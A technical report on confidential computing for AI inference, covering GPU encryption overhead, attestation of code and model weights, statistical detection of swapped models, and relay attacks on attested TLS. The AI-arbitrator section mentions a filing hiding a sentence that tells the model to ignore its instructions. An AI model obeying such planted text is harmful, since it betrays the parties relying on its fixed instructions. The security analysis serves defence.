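Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, does not support NVLink encryption, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Some of the confusion about NVLink comes from NVIDIA's announcement, which described the mode as removing NVLink encryption and so might suggest that customers could choose to keep it.

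The main memory of these data-centre GPUs is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Hopper leaves it unencrypted. The firewall keeps the host's software out, and an attacker with physical access would have to open the package and probe the connections inside to read the data. NVIDIA's design is not meant to withstand such sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues note that such attacks would quite likely destroy the chip.

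The evidence on Blackwell is less consistent. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, introduced HBM encryption, but they could not test one because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but they tested only performance, not security.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper lists NVLink encryption as a Blackwell feature, but not HBM encryption. It does mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but Nertney used almost the same phrase in the 2023 paper on Hopper, so it can't be evidence of a new feature. The release notes specify encrypted traffic to external memory for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory is outside the GPU package, but not for the B200. The safest reading is that the B200, like Hopper, relies on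 the firewall and the packaging to protect HBM, so customers who need encrypted HBM can't count on having it.

NVIDIA plans to protect larger groups of GPUs in its next generation. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them form a single protected system.

### How much speed it costs

Chrapek and colleagues rented two virtual machines from Microsoft Azure, one confidential and one ordinary, each with a single H100 GPU. On both, they ran Llama2 7B, a small language model, using vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The confidential machine generated 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second. The difference shrank as inputs got longer and as the GPU processed more requests together in a batch.

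Protecting a CPU slowed inference about as much. When the same model ran on a CPU alone, using an Intel TDX virtual machine reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7%. Confidential GPUs were much faster than CPUs, but for small batches each generated token cost up to twice as much. The price difference disappeared at a batch size of 128.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested Blackwell on one server with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with protection on and off on the same hardware. Most of the tests used the serving program SGLang.

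| Model | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 16 to 64 | SGLang as released | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 8 | vLLM as released | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | 16 to 64 | SGLang as released | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 1 to 32 | SGLang with patches | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 4 | 32 | SGLang with patches | 1.5% |
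| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 8 | 32 | SGLang with patches | 2.8% to 3.6% |

In the worst case, users would notice a delay. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. For Nemotron under the same load, the time per token rose only from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead on Blackwell in its own tests with Qwen 3.5 on SGLang. Both companies benefit from a low figure, but Asad and Grunseid also published their unfavourable results. Their 33% loss with vLLM on a B200 is hard to reconcile with the 4.4% to 7.5% that Chrapek and colleagues measured with an older version of vLLM on an H100. The tests used different GPUs, CPUs and models, so the gap doesn't show that Blackwell's protection is slower.

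### Where the time goes

The GPU runs the model on plain text in its own memory, so its computing speed hardly changes. On a single GPU, most of the delay comes from the commands that the CPU sends it. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it. If the CPU sends *n* commands for each step of text generation, the extra time per step is roughly

$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

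In the vLLM test, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The 2.28-millisecond difference is consistent with a delay of about 12 microseconds on each of the roughly 185 commands that vLLM sends per step. Encrypting data accounted for only 0.5% of CPU time, so a faster cipher would barely help. Larger batches reduce the delay per request because one set of commands serves more requests.

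Sending fewer commands also reduces the slowdown. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations once and lets the CPU start all of them with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a small program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step. Protection slowed the program by a factor of 2.41 when it sent the commands separately, but by a factor of only 1.04 when a graph combined them. Real serving programs usually cannot fit a whole step into one graph, so they gain less.

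The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy, which leaves the GPU idle in the meantime. In the test with 64 requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron doesn't have this loss because its design already prevents the overlap.

The main patch moves the copy between the CPU and GPU to a separate thread so the GPU can keep working. Popular serving programs did not yet include this patch by default when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. A provider's performance loss may therefore depend more on its software version than on its hardware.

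When a model is split over several GPUs, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. NVLink encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a very small transfer from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on users depends on the task, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt but much less for each token they generate. On eight GPUs with prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when replies were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. These figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points, but the trend was consistent across four reply lengths.

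Using more GPUs than a model needs increases the loss from encryption. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much on four GPUs as on eight, and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

Large transfers over PCIe slow down the most, but this matters mainly when a server loads a model. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second in one protected test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2. The CPU encrypts data for each GPU on roughly one core at a time, so adding threads does not help. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, which encrypts faster on recent processors.

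With trusted I/O, the GPU would no longer need the staging buffer or the extra copying. NVIDIA expects it to be faster than the current method, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

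## How a report can name the code and the model weights

Encryption keeps the host from reading a prompt on its way to the GPU, but the user also needs to know which program and AI model will receive it. The GPU's report names neither, so the evidence has to come from the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

### From the firmware to the settings

The launch measurement is the CPU's hash of the CVM's initial contents. It covers the firmware and, in many designs, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's command line (its start-up options). The containers (packaged programs), their settings and the model load later, so the provider has to link them to the launch measurement in some other way.

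Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in CVMs, does this by putting hashes inside files that it also hashes. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes the chain:

1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the command line.
2. The command line contains the hash of a configuration file. The CVM checks that the file on its disk matches.
3. The configuration file lists the containers to run and a hash that represents the model's weights.
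4. The CVM checks the weights against that hash as it reads them.
5. The CVM starts the containers, including the inference program that runs the model.

If Tinfoil switched to another model, it would have to put a new hash in the configuration file. That would change the file's own hash, and with it the command line and the launch measurement. Switching to a different container would have the same effect, provided that the file identifies each container by its hash. A label such as "latest" would not be enough, because it could later refer to a different program without any change to the file.

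*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two other methods. In Confidential Containers, a system for running containers inside a CVM, the host fills in a field of the attestation at launch with the hash of a policy. The policy lists the hashes of the permitted containers. Software in the CVM checks the policy against the field and starts only those containers. The verifier reads the same field, so it would detect a host that entered the hash of a laxer policy.

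The second method records files as the CVM uses them. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes each file that its rules cover, adds the hash to a log and uses it to update a protected register. A verifier can recompute the register's value from the log to check that nobody removed an entry, and then reject a machine that has, for example, loaded a library with a known flaw. Intel's TDX can store the log's running hash in one of four hardware registers (Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain*). AMD's SEV has no such registers, so the same result takes more work in software (Edgeless Systems' *Intel TDX*).

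The proof does not cover anything that loads outside these chains. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from Kubernetes, a widely used system that distributes containers over many machines. In the company's version, the launch measurement covers a whole machine and is taken before anyone knows which containers will run on it. Two containers on that machine therefore have the same launch measurement even if one runs the advertised program and the other runs something else.

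Tinfoil also offers customers writable disks, which the measurement does not cover. The disks are encrypted, but a host could restore an older copy of one. If a service reads the model's instructions from such a disk, it could change them without changing its attestation.

The weights are the largest item a provider can leave out of the report. Measuring the model file takes extra engineering, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments do it. A service can therefore provide a valid attestation of its inference program without showing which model the program has loaded.

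### A hash tree over 140 gigabytes

Hashing the whole weights file once before loading it is the simplest check, but the host controls the disk and could swap the contents after the check and before the inference program reads them. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026) describes the company's solution, a hash tree that lets the CVM check every piece of the file as it reads it. Linux does this with dm-verity, which Android phones have long used to check their system files.

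Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each. Its weights fill 140 GB. The tree divides them into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), which gives

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 2}{4096} \approx 34.2 \text{ million blocks}$$

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes. Each level of the tree therefore needs about 1/128 as many blocks as the level below it.

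| Level | Blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | The weights |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the data blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The four levels of hashes take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB. That is 0.8% of the size of the weights, the same share Tinfoil measured on real models. The root hash is the hash of the single block at the top. It is 32 bytes long, so it fits in a configuration file or on the command line.

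When the inference program reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with its entry in level 1. It then hashes the level 1 block containing that entry and compares the result with the entry in level 2, and so on up to the root hash. This takes at most five hashes. If any comparison fails, the program gets a read error instead of the data.

The kernel's settings matter as much as the root hash. *dm-verity*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes an option that logs corrupted blocks but still lets programs read them. Another option checks each block only the first time it is read, so it misses later tampering. A verifier has to check that the measured configuration turns both options off.

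Tinfoil needed about four minutes to build the disk image and tree for a 183 GB model. Loading a model from a fast disk takes roughly 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the checks have no effect on speed.

The tree covers the file on disk, but not what the inference program does with it. The program could reduce the precision of the weights after reading them, or add a small file of adjustments that changes the model's behaviour. A user who wants to know which model is answering also needs measurements of the program and its settings.

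### A key for approved software only

A hash tree does nothing to stop the host from copying the weights. Confidential AI describes a company that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer, who will run it on the customer's own servers. The company can keep the weights secret by releasing the decryption key only to software it has approved:

1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted disk.
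2. It gives the key to a key broker, a program in a separate CVM, along with a policy that lists the approved software.
3. The customer starts the inference program in a CVM, which sends its attestation to the broker.
4. The broker checks the attestation against the policy and, if it matches, sends the key to the CVM.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

If the customer runs a different program, or the same program with different start-up options, the broker withholds the key. The options matter because an approved program might have one that saves a copy of the model.

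Confidential AI's broker also had to tell apart containers on the same machine, since their launch measurements are identical. It could not rely on Kubernetes' central controller to identify them, because the design treats the controller as a possible attacker. A request for the key must therefore include evidence of both which container is making it and what the machine loaded at launch.

Key release mainly protects the model's owner. It shows a user that the CVM could obtain a certain key, but the CVM might also hold a second, cheaper model that needs no key. A provider that also wants to convince its users can combine the two methods by using an encrypted disk whose root hash is in the measurement, an option Tinfoil offers.

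### What a hash of secret weights shows

Anyone can check the root hash of a public model. Tinfoil's tool downloads a specific version of the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and arranges the files in a fixed order, so that everyone who runs it gets the same hash.

If the weights are secret, outsiders have only the hash. A hospital that tested a model in January can still use it to check in June whether the provider has replaced the model, because a matching hash means the file is the same. But the hash does not show how the developer trained the model, whether it is as large as advertised or how it behaves. In Imamura's words, a verifier of secret software learns only that "something with this digest is running". A provider could publish the hash of a small model under the name of a large one from the start, and every later check would pass.

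Researchers are trying to provide more information about a secret model without revealing the model itself. Tinfoil (2026) describes a project in which Alejandro Tlaie Boria of the Brussels think tank Pour Demain worked on evaluating secret weights inside a protected machine. The auditor supplies the test, the AI lab supplies the weights, and only the results leave the machine, with proof of which test ran on which weights. The prototype in *PAL\*M* (2026) produces similar proofs for fine-tuning (further training), quantization (compression to a lower precision) and a model's benchmark score.

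Imamura proposes the same approach for secret source code. In a small demonstration, a security scanner examined a Python program inside an Intel SGX enclave, and the enclave signed the findings together with the program's hash. Imamura also notes that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so customers should specify in advance which tests they require. Even then, a signed benchmark score covers only that benchmark, and the model may behave differently on other prompts.

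### Rebuilding the program from its source

Experts read source code, but the processor measures the binary, the file that a compiler makes from it. Someone therefore has to show that the binary was compiled from that source code. This is difficult because compilers often insert the date or the names of local folders, so two people who compile the same code can get different hashes.

A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone can then compile the published source and compare the hash of the result with the reference value, and users can rely on any of these people they trust. Without one, users have to trust whoever compiled the program. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025), for instance, says that the company relied on GitHub's automated build service and was working on reproducible builds. Tinfoil now says that rebuilding its CVM image produces a byte-for-byte identical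 copy.

In *Transparency has value*, the blogger deeglaze cites the messaging service Signal and Amazon's cloud firmware as working examples of reproducible builds, but doubts that many projects can keep their builds reproducible. New versions of compilers and libraries tend to reintroduce differences between binaries built from the same source. The alternative is to compile the program inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the hashes of the source and the binary together. This also works for source code that the developer keeps secret, but users then have to trust the build program and the hardware it runs on. With either method, a compromised compiler could add a back door that doesn't appear in the source.

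Published source code is also of limited use without documentation. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) contrasts Intel's TDX software, which has reproducible builds and extensive documentation, with AMD's SEV firmware, whose source is public but lacks even basic documentation.

Model weights have no equivalent of readable source code. Retraining a large model to check its weights would be far too expensive and would rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Only the packaging of the weights is reproducible, so outsiders can confirm that a server uses a particular public file but not where the numbers in it came from.

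### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

Most AI services offer no attestation, so researchers have tried to tell from the answers alone whether a provider runs the model it sells. Their tests compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model, and the results are probabilities.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints of three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Their fingerprinting program sends selected questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints did not match the advertised model. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the program missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so errors alone are unlikely to explain so many mismatches.

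The program's results are less convincing on which model was answering. The fingerprints of two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse, so fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their classifier recognised 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. Answers from some gateways also failed to reflect facts from earlier in a long conversation. These gateways may have switched to a cheaper model or silently cut off the start of the conversation, but the test could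 not distinguish between the two.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, which are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A more sensitive statistical test also failed when the compressed model produced only 20% of the answers. Requiring identical answers doesn't work either, because even with random sampling turned off, commercial services never exactly matched the output of the researchers' local copies of the same models over 100 prompts.

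Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for providers that swap the model in only some requests. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer. For the token at position *t*, let *s*ₜ be the surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token), *H*ₜ the surprise to expect on average and *σ*ₜ² its variance. The score of an answer is

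$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Honest providers choose different sampling settings, which shift all the scores together. The test first corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if this count is higher than an honest provider's settings would produce.

With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, on its developer's own platform and with long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were swapped.

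A service can also run the right model badly. All three shadow APIs passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through these APIs, against 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

| Change by the provider | Tests of the answers | Attestation of weights and settings |
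|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | Usually detect it | Different hash |
| Previous release of the same model | Sometimes miss it | Different hash |
| Compressed weights | Often miss them | Different hash, if it covers the stored file and the program's compression setting |
| Right model with less reasoning | Fingerprints miss it, but benchmarks can reveal it | Different hash, if the setting is in the measured configuration |

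Attestation is the stronger evidence where it is available and complete. Tests are still worth running on an attested service because they do not depend on the hardware and could reveal a model that the provider mislabelled from the start.

### An arbitrator with one fixed instruction text

Suppose a supplier and a buyer disagree about a late delivery and agree to let an AI model decide. The operator promises both sides that the model will receive fixed instructions to apply only the written contract, but each side worries that the operator favours the other. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) studies such services, whose users trust the protected hardware but not each other or the server.

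Measuring the instruction text alone would leave the operator many ways to influence the verdict.

| What to measure | What the operator could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Use a model trained to side with buyers |
| Instruction text, and the template that joins it to the filings | Add "if in doubt, find for the buyer" |
| Inference program and sampling settings | Lower the length limit so that the supplier's longer filing loses its last pages |
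| Source of randomness | Repeat the case until the buyer wins |
| Tools, such as a search function | Hide rulings that help the supplier |
| Routing code | Send this one case to another model |

Routing code needs to name the exact release of each model's repository, as well as being measured. Tinfoil builds its list of models into its router, a program that passes each request to the right CVM, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. But each entry on the list points to a public code repository, and the router accepts the latest release, which makes updates convenient. For the arbitrator, the operator could release a new instruction text the night before the hearing without changing the router's measurement, so the parties would also have to check the measurement of the model's own CVM.

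The randomness needs a rule of its own. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a close case can go either way. If the buyer would win 30% of the time, an operator who secretly runs the case five times has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of getting at least one verdict for the buyer. To prevent this, the supplier and the buyer can each choose a secret random number and first exchange only the hashes of their numbers. They then reveal the numbers *r*ₛ and *r*ᵦ, and the program starts its random generator from

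$$\text{seed} = H(r_S \,\|\, r_B)$$

Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's. The parties also need a rule for what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its number. The same seed may still produce different verdicts, since small differences in GPU calculations can change a token. The program should therefore accept each case only once, and the parties need a record outside the CVM in case the operator restarts the CVM from an earlier state.

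The launch measurement cannot include the filings, which arrive later. The CVM can instead sign them with the verdict. *KNOX* (2026) presents a system that hashes the weights once per run, and the input and output of every call, so that nobody can silently substitute another model. For the arbitrator, the signed record could be

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(w),\ H(p),\ H(x_S),\ H(x_B),\ \text{seed},\ H(y)\big)$$

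where *w* stands for the weights, *p* for the instruction text, *x*ₛ and *x*ᵦ for the two filings and *y* for the verdict. The supplier can hash its own filing and see whether the operator dropped a page.

The record does not show whether the filings are true. If the buyer submits a forged delivery note, the CVM will still sign its hash. The record also does not show whether a web page retrieved by a measured search tool is true, because the page's owner can change it at any time. A filing might also contain a hidden sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions, and the model might then disobey the fixed text even though that text is still in place.

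Confidential evidence is another problem. Duddu and He found that a model in protected hardware can still reveal one party's secrets in its answers to another. Their system trains the model not to do this and adds a separate filter program that rewrites any answer that reveals secrets. An arbitrator with such a filter would have to measure the filter too, since it can change the wording of the verdict.

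## How the proof is tied to the user's connection

A genuine report can come from a machine other than the one the user is connected to. Suppose a dishonest provider owns two servers, a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with approved software and an ordinary computer that stores every prompt. A user's device connects to the ordinary computer and asks for a report. The ordinary computer fetches one from the CVM and passes it on. Every signature and measurement is correct, so the device sends its prompt to the computer that stores it.

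This is a relay attack, in which the attacker uses genuine evidence from one machine to authenticate a connection to another. The user may not notice it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a form in which the attacker reads the request but has the genuine service compute the answer, so the reply looks normal.

### A random number and a key inside the report

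The usual remedy relies on a field in the report that the CVM can fill with any value:

1. The client sends the server a fresh random number, *n*.
2. The CVM creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. The CVM hashes *n* together with the public key and asks the processor for a signed report containing the hash.
4. The client checks the report, then recomputes the hash from its own number and the public key it received.
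5. If the two hashes match, the client encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

The field therefore contains

$$H(n \,\|\, k_{\text{public}})$$

The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key shows which machine can read the prompt. The ordinary computer in the example can still forward the CVM's report, but it cannot decrypt what the client then sends. If it substitutes its own public key, the hashes no longer match.

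The processor signs whatever value the CVM supplies without checking what it means. Tying the proof to the user's connection therefore depends on the program in the CVM, which must supply its own public key as that value and keep the private key secret. A client that doesn't check the program's measurements cannot rely on the key.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, and found that the system's attestation reports originally contained no random number from the client and no timestamp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An attacker who broke into one CVM once could therefore have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere in the world.

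Meta fixed this before launch by adding a random number that the client already sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, says that the CVM also creates a new key pair for each connection request. A stolen key should therefore be useless for later connections.

### Attested connections and encrypted requests

Services use the attested key in two main ways. One is attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts web connections. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret and the server signs the exchange with its private key. In attested TLS, the client also receives a report that contains a hash of the matching public key. In the other approach, the client encrypts each request to an attested key, as Apple's devices do, and sends the ciphertext over an ordinary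 connection.

| | Attested TLS | Encrypting each request |
|---|---|---|
| Job of the attested key | Identifies the server during the handshake | Protects the request itself |
| Route to the CVM | The TLS connection must stay unbroken until it reaches the CVM | Load balancers and gateways can forward the ciphertext |
| Use of one report | One connection, if the report contains the client's random number | Many requests, until the key expires |
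| If someone steals the private key | The thief can impersonate the server, but cannot decrypt recorded connections | The thief can decrypt every request to that key, including recorded ones |

Large services put many machines between the user and the CVM, so keeping the TLS connection unbroken takes some effort. Meta wraps the TLS messages inside other web requests so that its load balancers can pass them along, but only the CVM can decrypt them.

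Individually encrypted requests are simpler to route, but a stolen key does more damage. A provider can limit the damage by replacing its keys often. The client then needs a way to reject old reports, such as an expiry date, because it may have fetched the report before it had a request to send.

### Seven ways to connect a report to a handshake

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two co-authors tested whether attested TLS prevents relay attacks. They presented the results to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, and published a paper at the ESORICS 2026 security conference. An IETF area director had asked for an exhaustive study of designs that produce the report during the handshake.

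The researchers used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols. Its user describes the messages and keys as symbols and specifies what the attacker can do, such as intercepting and replacing messages. ProVerif then searches for an attack or proves that none exists under those assumptions. It can find a flaw in a protocol's design, but not a programming mistake in a product.

In Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, the property to prove is that the client and the attested server share the same secret whenever they use the same report. If *e* is a report, *x* the client's secret and *y* the server's, then

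$$\forall e, x, y:\ \mathrm{Client}(e,x) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e,y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

If *x* and *y* differ, the client has a connection to some other machine. The researchers tested the property for three secrets, which they call binding levels:

1. The shared secret from the key exchange.
2. The client's handshake key, which encrypts its last message of the handshake.
3. The client's application key, which encrypts the prompt.

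A design that achieves level 3 also achieves the other two. The seven designs differ in what the CVM puts in the report.

| Method | Value in the report | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS random number | Meta, as listed in March 2026 |
| 2 | A separate random number for attestation | No product named |
| 3 | An "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | No product named |
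| 4 | The server's public key | No product named |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | No product named |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | An early IETF draft |

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven allowed relay attacks. Their common weakness is that none of the values contains a secret known only to the client and the server. The random numbers and the public key are not secret, and anyone who sees the client's first message can compute the early exporter, so combining these values does not produce a secret either.

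The researchers proposed a new design, but Sardar and colleagues concluded that a report made during the handshake can reach at most level 2. The application key depends on the handshake messages up to and including the server's last one. The server sends its report before that last message, so the report cannot contain a value based on all of those messages.

### What the attacker needs

With method 1, the attacker only has to pass the random number to a genuine machine and return its report. The attacker does not need to steal a key because the report does not include one.

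The methods that include the server's public key are harder to attack because the attacker must first obtain the matching private key from the CVM. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, lists possible ways to extract the key: physical access to the server, side channels (clues such as timing) and transient execution attacks (which exploit work that a processor does in advance and then discards). OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as highly complex, requiring local access and some privileges.

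A key may also leak because the provider made a mistake when creating or distributing it. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. They do not claim that the flaw produced weak keys in any attested TLS product, but a valid report would not show that a key was weak.

If a key stolen from a CVM stays valid, one break-in is enough to intercept later connections from a different machine. An attacker who can steal the key could often read prompts from the CVM's memory too, but Trail of Bits considers a single break-in much easier than a lasting one that captures every session. Creating a new key for each connection, as Meta does, removes much of the advantage of stealing a key, because the attacker would have to steal each one while the client was still waiting for the handshake to finish.

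Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, also objected that Meta's use of the TLS random number does not make a report fresh. This is hard to accept as stated, since a number the client has just chosen rules out any report recorded earlier. A separate number would not stop a live relay either, because method 2 uses one and also failed to stop it. Their classification of Meta under method 1 is also doubtful, because the white paper says the report contains a hash of the public key, which fits their later classification under method 6.

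### Affected products and the replies

CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI, a system for running AI in CVMs. NVD lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on AMD and Intel processors. No patch was available when the record appeared on 26 March 2026, almost six months after the researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor. The mitigations recommended in the record, updated firmware and strict attestation policies, reduce the risk but do not remove it.

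Sardar and colleagues list further advisories from Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, and from Privasys, another vendor. By September they counted 14 published entries, some with a higher severity than the original. The total overstates the evidence against the protocol design, because three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI and two others concern problems outside that design. One of the two is a verifier mistake that let a version accept AMD reports with an empty data field. The other, from Edgeless Systems, concerns policies that missed some substituted container images.

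The vendors responded in different ways:

- Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledged the weakness. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, later announced a redesign that reaches level 2.
- Privasys archived its old design in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had its prototype's code archived in July.
- Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in September.
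- Meta's white paper names the theft of a connection key as a threat and relies on the client's random number to prevent replays. Sardar and colleagues consider this design vulnerable too.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, another confidential-computing vendor, accepts the findings but argues that the flaw lies in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation as a whole. The ProVerif results support that reading. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the flaw's severity score is higher than those of several attacks on processors. That comparison is weak, since an attacker may first need one of those processor attacks to steal the key.

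### The debate at the IETF

*SEAT Use Cases* (2026) is a draft written as input to the IETF's working group on attested connections, SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport). It sets out requirements and leaves the protocol design to other documents. The draft for one vulnerable design was withdrawn in July. A related draft uses a different value in the report and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say its first attestation still allows relays, and they ask why anyone would keep it if the second provides the protection.

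They prefer to attest only after the handshake. At that point both sides have the connection's final secrets, and the CVM can put a value derived from them in its report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the user and another to the CVM, with different secrets, so the CVM's report does not match the user's connection. A draft submitted to the IETF does this with exported authenticators, a TLS feature for proving an identity over a connection that is already open. Trail of Bits recommended the same approach to developers. Attesting after the handshake also allows a client to request new reports during a long connection.

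In March, Sardar and colleagues knew of no attack on this approach, but that does not prove that none exists. The application has to wait for the report before it sends a prompt, and its protocol must change to allow for this. Attesting during the handshake also requires changes to the application, as well as invasive changes to TLS itself. Sardar co-wrote the exported-authenticator draft, so he is also arguing for his own proposal. The paper calling the alternative harmful is an individual submission and does not state the IETF's position.

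In March, Reddy announced a draft meant to stop attackers from pairing a genuine attestation report with a different private key, which is a risk when a verifier checks the two separately. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's community site, recommends protecting the key with SVSM, a more privileged layer inside an AMD CVM.

### Who performs the check

All of these designs depend on the client's software to check the report correctly. The WhatsApp app includes AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and other rules for the check. Meta writes the app, so users still rely on Meta for the check, but outside researchers can reverse-engineer an installed app and see whether it rejects a bad report.

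A web page is harder to audit, because the provider can send new code at every visit. It could send most people a page that checks the proof and send one journalist a page that always displays "verified". *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (2024) notes that browsers have no built-in support for attestation in the TLS handshake, and proposes a separate application on the user's machine. Such a program offers independent protection only if someone other than the provider has written or reviewed it.

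An ordinary gateway decrypts the user's request and encrypts it again for the provider. It can therefore read and change everything without breaking any cipher, as *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) explains. If the gateway checks the provider's attestation report and sends the user only the result, the user has to trust the gateway that the report passed.

The gateway can run in its own CVM so that the user can check its program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a gateway whose protected program forwards each request and answer unchanged and keeps no logs of their contents. This protects the prompt from the gateway's operator, but not from the AI provider unless the gateway's program also checks an attestation from that provider.

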